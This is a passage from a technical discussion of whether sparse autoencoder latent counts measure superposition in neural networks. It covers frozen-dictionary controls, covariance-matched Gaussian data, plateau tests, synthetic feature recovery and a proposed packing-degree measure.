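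Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a true feature, because the probability that a given feature lies within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is right for a close match, but a soft-frozen direction can still move partway toward a feature. It only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, so it can be 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. Its cosine with a feature can therefore reach about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in this layer. This means a soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal, so the fully frozen version is the cleaner control.

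The fully trained SAEs also beat the restricted versions more often than the word "match" in the paper's abstract suggests. Across models and layers, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Shi and colleagues add that a frozen dictionary did markedly worse in a different test, of whether a few edits could control how GPT-2 small completes a sentence. Training the directions therefore matters, but good scores on these benchmarks, together with tens of thousands of live latents, are not enough to show that the latents are features.

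### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A more direct control for counting would replace the activations with Gaussian data that has the same mean and covariance but no sparse features. If an SAE gave similar counts for both datasets, the count would come from the covariance and the SAE's settings. Any difference between the counts would have to come from structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

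Five latents can exactly rebuild either the two-neuron pentagon or the round cloud with the same covariance, but adding more latents helps tell them apart. For the pentagon, extra latents can lower the average penalty by less than 2 percent, and only because several features are sometimes active together. For the cloud, they can lower it by 14 percent. The count therefore has a fairly clear stopping point at five for the pentagon, but no natural stopping point for the cloud.

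No practical dictionary can cover every direction in a wide layer, so extra latents should reduce the error on Gaussian data only slowly. OpenAI researchers found this when they compared GPT-2 activations with Gaussian data of the same dimension. According to Shi and colleagues, the part of the error that depended on dictionary size fell with an exponent of about −0.26 for GPT-2 and −0.04 for the Gaussian data, so doubling the dictionary removed about 16 percent of that error for GPT-2 and 3 percent for the Gaussian data. This is good evidence that GPT-2's activations have structure that Gaussian data lacks, but the comparison matched only the dimension, so an uneven spectrum could account for some of the difference.

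Heap and colleagues also used Gaussian controls for synthetic data and word vectors, but they describe matching only the mean and standard deviation. Korznikov and colleagues estimated the full covariance of real activations, but they used it to draw random dictionary directions, not to generate data. None of the three groups compared counts on real activations with counts on covariance-matched Gaussian data.

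Even a clear difference in that test wouldn't prove superposition. The time-of-year circle, for example, has a very different distribution from a round Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, but it represents only one angle.

### Does the count level off?

If a count reflects the network and not the dictionary, it should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons that learned three parity tasks, each requiring the network to tell whether four bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They varied the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 latents and the penalty strength λ from 0.01 to 10. With λ of at least 0.1, the count F levelled off as the dictionary grew, although at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. With λ at 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting.

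This is the best reply to the worry about arbitrary counts, since it shows that F needn't follow D. But it is hard to know which penalty is strong enough for another network. If the dictionary directions keep their length, multiplying the activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the penalty by only 10. A λ of 0.1 then has the same effect as 0.01 had before, and in this experiment F levelled off at 0.1 but grew at 0.01. In the test with two Gaussian clouds, even penalties near 7 were too weak to make two latents the better choice.

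A plateau in the feature count also shows only that the SAE's decomposition has stabilised. If the sparsity penalty is strong enough to make the SAE learn combinations of colours and shapes instead of each colour and shape separately, the count can be stable but wrong.

Bereska and colleagues' advice to use F for comparing networks still seems right if the SAE settings are identical and the errors are similar. Rescaling the activations first would be safer, since the same λ is a weaker penalty in a network with larger activations.

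Methods that decompose a network's weights instead of its activations may have less trouble with splitting. Shi and colleagues describe one that found between 6,500 and 7,000 active components in a small language model, even when the number of available components varied eightfold. The components are pieces of computation, so their number isn't a count of stored features.

### Checking against known features

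With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the true features and can check directly whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, the widely used BatchTopK architecture explained 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. The TopK architecture, which allows a fixed number of active latents on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three architectures 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features.

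A dictionary can therefore have as many latents as the network has features, even though almost none of those latents match a feature. This test was demanding, though, because the layer was about as full as it could be. Even a good nonlinear decoder needs a width of order 20 ln(3,200/20), or about 100, to recover 20 active features out of 3,200.

The sparsity setting can matter just as much as the architecture. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 neurons:

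| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAE with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest features. Eight suitable latents can rebuild any vector in eight dimensions, so an SAE that can use 9 or 13 can reconstruct its inputs without finding the sparse features. The right setting is easy to choose in this toy model because we know that only about one of the 22 features is active at a time, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a language model.

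Bal then checked whether each recovered feature's latent fired when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 never did, and in a poorly trained one 17 never did. One cause is the usual matching rule, which ignores the sign of the cosine. If two features point in opposite directions, a single latent matches both perfectly but fires for only one of them.

### Counting features that a decoder can recover

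Shi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the packing degree. It is the largest number of features that together meet the interference and recoverability conditions for superposition, divided by the width m. The researcher has to state both the tolerance ε and the kinds of decoder allowed. A value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than neurons. (A layer whose features are all at right angles scores 0, because none of them overlap.)

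For two rare features on one neuron, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder. With a linear decoder, it is 0 for any tolerance below one half. The pentagon, with each feature active 5 percent of the time, shows how wide the range can be:

- The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.4 on each feature.
- The ReLU encoder given earlier for the pentagon has an R² of about 0.87.
- An unrestricted decoder has an R² of 0.99999. The 32 possible combinations of on-off features produce 31 different points, and only "all five active" coincides with "none active".

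The ReLU encoder counts all five features at a tolerance of 0.15 but none at 0.1. The unrestricted decoder counts all five at either tolerance, but only if the activations are exact and each feature is strictly on or off.

An SAE's encoder can limit what the SAE recovers. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when two or more features may be active together, a one-step encoder can't recover every sparse combination that a better decoder can.

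For example, suppose three features point to the corners of a triangle in a plane, and at most two are active at once, with any positive values. Each pair covers a different third of the plane, so a decoder can find which third the activation vector h is in and solve for the two values exactly. A one-step encoder reads feature 1 by taking the inner product of h with some vector u and applying a ReLU. For features 2 and 3 not to affect this reading, u must be perpendicular to both of their directions, w_2 and w_3. Only the zero vector is, and its inner product with h is always zero, so it can't read feature 1.

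The packing degree avoids many of the errors above because splitting a latent or enlarging the dictionary doesn't add features to a fixed list. But computing it requires that list and each feature's true value on every input, both of which are unknown for a trained network.

Using latents in place of features would be circular. The SAE computes every latent from h, so using its encoder as the test's decoder would recover each one with an R² of 1. All 365 latents on the time-of-year circle would pass the test. More generally, some decoder can recover any quantity computable from the activations, so without a fixed list of features the count has no upper limit.

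The criterion works when the features come from an independent source. In Prieto and colleagues' text autoencoder with 800 neurons, about 5.7 words per neuron reached an R² of 0.5, a loose threshold for counting a feature as recoverable. For a language model, researchers can apply the same test to properties they name in advance, such as the language of a passage or the first letter of a word. If more than m of these properties overlap and pass, the layer holds more recoverable features than neurons, but the total covers only the properties they tested.
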